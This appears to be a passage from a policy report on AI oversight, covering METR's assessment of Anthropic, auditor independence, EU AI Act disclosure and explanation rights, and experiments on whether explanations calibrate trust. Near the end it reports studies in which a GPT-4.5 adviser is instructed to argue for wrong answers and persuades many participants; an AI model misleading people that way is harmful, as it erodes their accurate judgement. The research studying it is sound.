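METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had much deeper access than any of New York's applicants or officials. In November 2026 it reported on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

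METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

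METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was an index combining many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

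Readers can examine the reasoning about the index, but much of the rest is hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since rivals would like to know which uses of AI save the most research time. But Anthropic could also use such a broad right to hide evidence that is merely embarrassing.

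METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still cannot judge how METR weighed the missing evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another evaluator might have settled on 1.5 after seeing the same files.

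For the hidden part, the public has to decide whether to trust METR, and METR's record gives some reason to do so. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and insufficiently detailed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's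 review prompted the announcement, but an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have published that review.

METR's position is still fragile, because no law requires Anthropic to invite it back. A second evaluator could reduce the public's dependence on METR by reading the full version and reporting whether the redactions were reasonable. METR has done this itself in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on both the full and the redacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues, who count that review among the first audits at AAL-1, also suggest sending disputes over redactions to arbitration.

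### Who pays the auditor

O'Neill joked in her lecture that to a manager, a good auditor "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". An auditor who depends on the manager for her next contract has a reason to do so. The American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues give them as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

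Banning fees that depend on the result is an obvious first step, but an auditor may still hope for more work from the company. Some rules in other industries therefore limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such limits are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditing firm that worked only for six developers and charged them equally would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above both limits. It would need other kinds of clients, or the limit would have to be higher.

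Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they audit, that they disclose other financial ties, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. A strict waiting period could exclude many of the best-qualified people, who often come from the developers. As a compromise, recent employees could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit.

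Someone other than the company could also pay for audits. Insurers are a natural choice, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Regulators could run a fund, or the industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence about how well each works.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Plants there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once,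 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. A smoke measurement is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that auditors report differently when the people they audit no longer control their work and income.

### Missing standards and scarce skills

Even an auditor who wants to be honest needs criteria to audit against. The auditors Sewandono interviewed in 2023 were collecting questions from several frameworks, and had trouble combining them and deciding which were relevant. Sewandono merged 14 frameworks into one list of questions and suggested asking the people a system affects which topics matter most. In a trial on Amsterdam's crowd-monitoring system, this narrowed the list to questions about privacy, transparency and fairness. The method gives affected people some influence, although they may not think to ask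 about a fault they cannot see.

Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough. Since developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply industry standards and expert criteria as well, and to be free to choose their own tests.

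Skilled people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. In the wider market, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 (*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, 2025). Specialist third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market. The department thinks the whole market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI come down, which implies growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Training competent auditors that quickly would be difficult, and weak firms would find plenty of customers in the meantime.

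Accreditation could help buyers recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with basic and specialist qualifications, and training for academics who already have many of the technical skills. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the US government set up after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies. It would inspect audits, have some of them repeated, and withdraw the credentials of firms that did poor work. Repeating a review can be informative. In New York, the original finding of one problem looked reassuring until the Comptroller reviewed the same reports.

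### Compulsory audits

Governments have begun to require or negotiate audits before these problems are solved. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which leaves some time to train auditors and agree on criteria. Because the law requires audits, a developer cannot stop inviting auditors after a bad report, though it may still be able to look for a more lenient auditor.

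The federal timetable is much shorter. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors, and possibly agree on what those auditors may see and publish, a month before the standards exist.

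## What consumers and affected people are told

Most people see only a notice that they are talking to a chatbot, a label on a video, or a letter rejecting their application. They will never read a regulator's file or an auditor's full report.

A buyer decides whether to pay for a system, a user decides how far to act on its output, and an affected person decides whether to challenge a decision about her. A chatbot subscriber is both buyer and user, but with the job-ranking software each role belongs to different people. The retail chain's managers can ask for a demonstration, compare suppliers and negotiate a contract. Its recruiters see rankings every day, but they read only the top quarter, so they will rarely notice a good candidate near the bottom. The applicants see the outcome and cannot choose another supplier, however much they know.

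### Notices and labels under Article 50

The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text of the AI Act's main rule on informing the public, contains five duties.

| Situation | Who must act | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Provider | A notice by the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| AI generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | A machine-readable mark that software can detect |
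| An organisation uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | A disclosure that the content is artificial |
| An organisation publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | A disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| A system reads people's emotions or sorts them by their biometric data | Deployer | A notice that the system is operating |

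Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the omnibus text on EUR-Lex, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the chatbot notice lets people "calibrate their trust in the content". It can only help a little, since good and bad chatbots carry the same notice. The Commission also excludes background systems from the notice requirement. If the retail chain used a chatbot to ask applicants about their experience, the chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, but Article 50 would not require any mention of the software that then ranked them.

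Even if everyone obeys the Act, a missing label is weak evidence that a person made something. The Act does not cover people who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons, and a newspaper can leave AI-written text unlabelled if an editor has checked its substance and not only its spelling.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet their duties to mark and label AI-generated content. The European Commission announced the final version in June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file. Several layers are useful because a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, but a watermark hidden in the image may survive.

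CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the providers that signed, and Lufthansa and Getty Images among the deployers. The Commission considers the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, but Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that following it is not conclusive evidence. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

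### The right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation if a deployer made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk system. The right covers systems in all the areas the Act lists, including hiring, except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

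The rejected accountant would therefore write to the retail chain, which may not know why the software gave her 41 out of 100 and could only pass on what the developer's software shows. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that puts it in plain terms and describes its limitations. This would help the chain avoid presenting a rough estimate as the definite reason for her rejection.

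Nobody can use Article 86 yet. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), slides in which the Commission answered questions about the postponement, explains that the article has no practical effect until some systems legally count as high-risk. For hiring systems, that will happen in December 2027. Even then, the exemption for older systems appears to cover the companies that use them as well as their providers. If the chain's software is on the market before that date and its design does not change significantly, the accountant may never be able to use Article 86.

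She may have a better claim under the GDPR, which already applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the GDPR's rules on decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. People are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law permits such a decision, they can also give their own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

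Whether the GDPR applies depends on what "solely automated" means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to the accountant, because no recruiter opened her application. If a recruiter had read it and rejected her partly because of the score, she would probably have to rely on Article 86 instead.

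The court also considered what counts as an explanation in a 2025 case about an Austrian customer denied a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that giving the customer a complicated formula is not enough. A company might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result. The accountant could then learn whether a German qualification would have put her in the top quarter, which is much more useful to her than the model's code.

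*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that automatically generated explanations are inadequate and that the law should interpret "explanation" broadly. This seems right for hiring. The accountant wants to know whether the chain had a good reason to reject her, and she can't tell that from a list of the factors that lowered her score.

### What the employer and the applicant would learn

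From December 2027, the Act will also require providers to give deployers instructions for using high-risk systems. Deployers will have to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. If these rules cover the ranking software, they will entitle the chain to instructions for using it, but the accountant only to be told that the chain is using it.

| Question | The retail chain | The rejected accountant |
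|---|---|---|
| Did AI play a part? | It bought the software | The chain has to tell her |
| How accurate is the software? | The instructions give its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | She has no general right to the figures |
| Why did she get a low score? | It has the score, the logs and any explanation the software provides | She can request the main elements of the decision |
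| How did similar applicants do? | It can work this out from its records | She learns nothing unless the chain publishes it |
| What can she or the chain do? | Change how it uses the ranking, or change supplier | Complain, or contest the decision if it was solely automated |

The fourth row matters most for discrimination. Suppose the accountant learns that the software did not recognise her qualification. She might think it was a one-off mistake, while the chain could see from its records that the same thing happened to 300 other people. An individual explanation can be accurate and still hide a pattern. A court or an equality authority might make the chain reveal the other cases, but only if someone first suspects a pattern.

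### Costly and cheap cues

Even accurate information affects trust only through what people notice and how they interpret it. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes this process in a model called MATCH. Users judge an AI model's ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process from *cues*, because they cannot see these qualities directly. A cue is any information in the system that contributes to their judgement, such as the answers it gives, an accuracy figure, a certificate or the design of the app.

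People process cues either *systematically*, by examining the information carefully, or *heuristically*, by applying a rule of thumb such as "experts approved it, so it must be good". They tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the evidence. This is often sensible, because nobody can investigate every app and some rules of thumb are usually right.

Liao and Sundar illustrate the model with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends the suggestions to their doctors to check. The doctor can compare a suggestion with her own diagnosis, but the patient cannot, and he may trust the app because it agrees with what he already suspected. Its sleek design and friendly chatbot also raise his trust, though neither is related to its medical accuracy.

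They call a cue *warranted* if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and it leads the intended users to an accurate judgement. To discourage deception, they recommend "expensive" cues, based on the idea from evolutionary psychology that a signal is more reliable if sending it is too difficult for those who lack the quality.

In a hypothetical example, two companies sell symptom checkers. Doctors agree with 90% of the good app's suggestions and 55% of the bad one's. Each company would earn an extra €2 million if patients trusted its app.

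Both companies write "95% accurate" on the start screen, which takes almost no effort. The company with the bad app can get that figure without lying, by testing the app on easy cases. Patients who rely on the figure trust both apps equally, so it leads them to trust the bad app more than it deserves.

The doctors' verdicts are a costly cue. Suppose it costs €300,000 to build a feature that publishes every verdict from patients' own doctors. The company with the good app displays 90% agreement, gains €2 million in sales and is €1.7 million better off. The company with the worse app would display 55% agreement, attract nobody and lose its €300,000, so it doesn't build the feature. A patient who picks the app that doctors agree with will usually choose well.

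The cue works because only a company with a good app profits from using it. If both companies spent €300,000 on a celebrity advertisement instead, both would gain €1.7 million and patients would not learn which app is good. Liao and Sundar define expense as any investment needed to make a cue believable, which does not distinguish these two cases clearly enough. They also regard certification by the company's own review board as a well-founded cue for patients, because they assume that HealthChecker's makers are honest. But a dishonest company could also set up a board, and a patient who sees the word "certified" may not check who issued the certification.

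Liao and Sundar acknowledge that costly cues put small companies at a disadvantage. A small developer with an excellent app may not have €300,000 to spend on proving its quality.

### How many people read and understand

Research on other kinds of disclosure suggests that few people will study long documents about AI. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

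Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should take about half an hour to read. Almost all missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Some participants may have been less careful because they were in a study, but tracking of real shoppers suggests that they behave similarly.

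People who read what they are told may still misunderstand it. In 2020 Debjani Saha and colleagues tested whether laypeople could understand three definitions of fairness used in machine learning research. One, equal opportunity, resembles the earlier criterion that qualified men and women should have similar chances of reaching the recruiters. Many participants struggled, and those who understood a definition better tended to like it less. A company that publishes its fairness figures may therefore get more approval from people who haven't understood them.

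These studies are better evidence about long documents for the general public than about short notices or explanations people have asked for. A one-line chatbot notice is much easier to understand than a contract or a fairness metric, and someone who has just lost a job opportunity has a stronger reason to read an explanation than a shopper has to read a licence.

### Public algorithm registers

Some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first well-known city registers in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. An entry typically states what a system does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. A person applying for a benefit could, in principle, look up the system before it affects them.

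In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had identified 433 AI systems that they were using, testing or developing, or had stopped using. Only 5% of these were in the national register. The register also includes simpler algorithms and local government systems, so it held many more entries than this suggests, but a citizen looking for a particular central government AI system would probably not have found it.

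The UK had a similar problem. It introduced a standard format for such records in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. For comparison, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded to a 2023 National Audit Office survey were already using AI, and many more planned to.

A register with gaps can mislead people. If a tenant finds no entry for her council's housing system, she may conclude that the council doesn't use AI, when in fact nobody has filled in the form. A council could prevent this by stating which departments have completed their search. Even a complete register would not show whether the public uses it. To use it, a tenant would have to know that it exists, guess which of several systems handled her case, and understand the entry.

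The UK format has a short summary for the public and a longer, more technical part for specialists. This follows research for the government in which a small group of citizens said what information they would want. The citizens did not expect most people to read the details, but wanted them available to experts and journalists.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that laws requiring disclosure to consumers usually fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that such a law works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. They consider each of these steps difficult.

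They think simpler documents would not solve this, because plain language doesn't make a complicated choice simple, and people face too many disclosures even if each one is short. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. Disclosure may also replace stronger rules, and it can help companies defend themselves when something goes wrong. On this view, a chatbot provider could point to its warning about mistakes instead of reducing them.

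Companies have begun to use part of this argument. When Meta signed the code of practice on AI-generated content, it warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", according to the trade publication PPC Land. The warning could be right even though Meta has an interest in fewer obligations. A person who sees 50 AI labels a day will probably stop noticing them, including the one on a deepfake of a politician.

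Defenders of disclosure reply that the public doesn't have to read disclosures because other people read them on its behalf. If a few careful shoppers avoid a bad product, the seller may improve it for everyone. Bakos and colleagues tested a version of this idea and doubted that one or two readers in 1,000 were enough. Rival firms have more expertise than shoppers and a strong motive to expose a competitor's faults, but they are likely to keep quiet about faults they share.

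The evidence that transparency helps journalists is better. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. The reporters had requested and obtained the model itself from the city, so they could test how different characteristics changed a person's score. They found that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised it. Few welfare recipients could have run that analysis, so the case supports giving specialists access more than sending notices to everyone.

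Advocacy groups can also combine information that is of little use to one person. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign in Germany asked people to request their own credit records and donate copies. Journalists analysed more than 2,000 of them and found people with poor scores even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them. Because the donors were volunteers, the sample could not show how common this was, but a single record would not have revealed the pattern. Rejected job applicants could give the explanations they received to a trade union, which might discover that the software had trouble with foreign qualifications.

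Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore strong against long documents that companies send to everyone, but weaker against material that specialists can test and explanations for people who have been harmed by a decision and want to challenge it. But specialists will not examine every system. Reporters are more likely to investigate a city's welfare model than a small employer's hiring software, so individual rights still matter for systems that nobody else examines.

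### Understanding without a choice

Suppose the city in the earlier emergency housing example clearly tells a family that software ranks applicants, what information the software uses and how often it makes mistakes. The family understands all this and thinks the error rate is too high, but only the city can offer them a home tonight.

The notice has fully informed the applicants, and their distrust may be warranted, but they still have to apply. They are much like the customers in Baier's example who have to keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food. The city would be wrong to count their applications as a sign of trust in its software, because they have no alternative.

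The same can happen in private markets. If a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, Article 50 requires that customers be told they are talking to an AI system, but it does not give them a right to speak to a person. If most large employers bought the same ranking software, the accountant could learn exactly why it rejects her and still find few large employers that would not reject her for the same reason.

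According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale pointed out in 2017 that an explanation can accurately identify what influenced a decision and still mean little to someone who cannot use it to challenge the decision or correct an error. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 itself grants only the explanation. A right to a new decision has to come from another law, such as the GDPR, or from the appeals procedure of the organisation that made the decision.

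Information still has some value for people with no alternative. The family could correct a wrong income figure, complain to an authority, or show the explanation to a lawyer or a local councillor. All of these take time, but the family needs somewhere to sleep tonight. A caseworker with the authority to overrule the ranking the same day would help them more than a clearer notice.

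## Whether explanations change trust

Suppose the retail chain adds a written explanation to every score, so that recruiters can see why the software ranked an applicant low. Frameworks and laws that call for explanations are based on the assumption that this will help recruiters trust the software when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers have often tested this assumption, usually by giving volunteers advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and recording what they do with it. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure trust.

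### Trust ratings and reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had 15 people judge loan applications with help from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 among people who saw no explanation and 4.22 among those who could question the system about its reasons. This is very weak evidence, because the 15 people were spread over four conditions. The questionnaire also includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time", which nobody should accept about a system that gets one loan in ten wrong. So a participant whose trust matched the system's accuracy would score lower than one who trusted it too much.

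Researchers can instead measure *reliance*, the share of the system's advice that people follow. They often measure two kinds of error, *over-reliance*, which is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and *under-reliance*, which is the share of right advice that they reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used measures like these. They argue that trust ratings cannot replace these measures, because people may trust a system merely because it agrees with them, or distrust one that they have to use anyway.

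A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two groups of recruiters use advice from software to decide whether each of 100 applicants is qualified. The advice is right for 70 applicants and wrong for 30, and only the second group sees explanations of it.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Right advice followed | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
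| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 72 |

With the explanations, the recruiters' trust rose by one point but became less well calibrated, which a survey of trust alone would not show. Under-reliance fell from 20% to 10%, but over-reliance rose from 40% to 70%. The recruiters used to follow right advice twice as often as wrong advice (80% against 40%), and now the gap is much smaller (90% against 70%).

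If the software had been right about 90 applicants and the recruiters had followed its advice at the same rates, the explanations would have raised the number of correct decisions from 78 to 84. The employer benefits from the explanations whenever the software is more than 75% accurate, because recruiters follow its advice more readily, even though they become worse at spotting its mistakes. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejects are worse off, because recruiters are less likely to notice the error. Sixteen of the 22 studies measured the accuracy of final decisions, which on its own can hide this harm.

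Over-reliance can also include coincidences. A recruiter who had already misjudged an applicant has not been misled when the software makes the same mistake. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore made their own decision first, saw the advice, and could then change their minds. This lets researchers calculate two further measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong first decisions followed by right advice

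relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions followed by wrong advice

Someone who always follows the software's advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A person who used the advice perfectly would score 1 on both.

### Correlations and counts

Most of the research on explanations and trust uses ratings. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results. Using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies, they found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both follow a bell curve, someone whose system is more explainable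 than the median has a 56% chance of trusting it more than the median, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak on the scale they cite, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

The studies behind the average also had very different results. Their I² is 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Judging by the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation could be close to zero in one setting and nearly 0.4 in another, so a developer who adds an explanation can't assume it will have the average effect.

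Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used interviews and observation. Ratings of clarity and trust may correlate because people who like a system call it both clear and trustworthy, as with the halo effect in vendor scoring. The correlation also does not show whether the systems deserved the trust. People sometimes trust a system for reasons other than its transparency. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to their trust, which came largely from knowing that researchers, not a for-profit company, had made the tool.

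A much larger collection separates surveys from experiments. For *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 claims from 31,741 papers. The effect of transparency on trust is the most common relationship in the collection, with 121 claims from 116 papers. These are the results for the two main types of evidence:

| Type of evidence | Trust increased | Trust decreased | No effect | Total |
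|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 94 | 7 | 2 | 103 |
| Controlled experiment | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

About 91% of the observational claims report an increase, compared with 57% of the experimental ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that these are counts of extracted claims, not pooled effects, and that several claims can come from one paper. The counts also do not show why the two rows differ, and a small experiment can miss a real effect. Still, one would expect this difference if some of the correlation in surveys came from people's general opinion of a system, because in an experiment the researcher decides who sees the explanation.

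One study in the collection tested four levels of transparency in a tool that suggested what to look at in a set of data. Transparency did not significantly change people's trust, whether the task was easy or hard. People used more of the suggestions in the hard task, although those suggestions were less accurate.

### Too much information and missed errors

Two earlier experiments shaped how researchers think about these results. In 2016 René Kizilcec published a study of 103 students on an online course who graded each other's work. Software then adjusted the grades to correct for biased or careless graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some read the explanation and also saw the original grades and the details of the calculation. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had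 read the short explanation. Adding the original grades and the calculation lowered their trust again. For students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to their trust.

People often cite this study as a warning against too much information, but it also shows that trust can change while the system stays the same. The same algorithm produced every student's grade, so the short explanation could increase a disappointed student's trust in the algorithm whether or not her grade was fair.

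Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured behaviour as well. In experiments with about 3,800 people, published in 2021, participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and participants saw either how it weighed them or only its estimate. People who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following them when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

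This result fits poorly with the idea that understanding a model leads to calibrated trust. The participants understood the clear model, but they still had to notice that a flat was unusual and that the model's usual arithmetic would fail for it.

### Explanations from language models

The models in those experiments could only show their numbers, but language models can write a confident argument for any answer, even a wrong one. That argument may not match how the model reached the answer.

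Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people judge AI answers they cannot check. They gave people who had finished secondary school eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

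| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group and no more wrong ones, so they told the two apart just as well as the group that saw both sides. Arguments for and against produced the lowest over-reliance, at 46.9%, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the seven-point improvement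 over the answer-only group has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The safest conclusion is that one-sided arguments made people more willing to accept answers in general, and that two-sided arguments are worth testing in a larger trial.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so it could not have known how the first model reached its answers. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which ones helped would have picked the one-sided arguments.

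Larger experiments offer little evidence that fluent explanations improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three groups also read an explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly change how accurate their decisions were. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and less able to tell good predictions from bad ones.

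*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when people received one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when the advice came in separate parts. But people were no better at catching wrong advice. They overrode 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

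### Assistants that are consistently wrong

People might learn from experience that a system is bad, even if explanations do not reliably expose it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing any data.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions it was always right, always wrong, or (in the first two experiments) right half the time. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the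 participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

The 123 students in the first experiment were told the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second were not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had little confidence in answering. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to persuade the student to give up an answer they knew.

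| Experiment | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment's figures are for people who had a conversation. Feedback made a large difference. Without it, people relied on an adviser that had been wrong four times about as much as on one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Even with feedback, unsure participants switched 61% of the time after the adviser had been wrong four times, well above the 40% or so that the researchers estimated would switch by chance.

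The same participants kept taking the advice, yet they rated their likelihood of following this adviser in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. That rating alone would have suggested that they distrusted it. In Sunny's study, ratings could be high even for a poor system, so they can mislead researchers in either direction.

The third experiment also comes closest to testing explanations. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a message stating the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the adviser was always wrong, and participants had initially been 95% sure of the right answer on average. Of those who saw only the message, 17% gave up the right answer, compared with 42% of those who heard arguments in a conversation.

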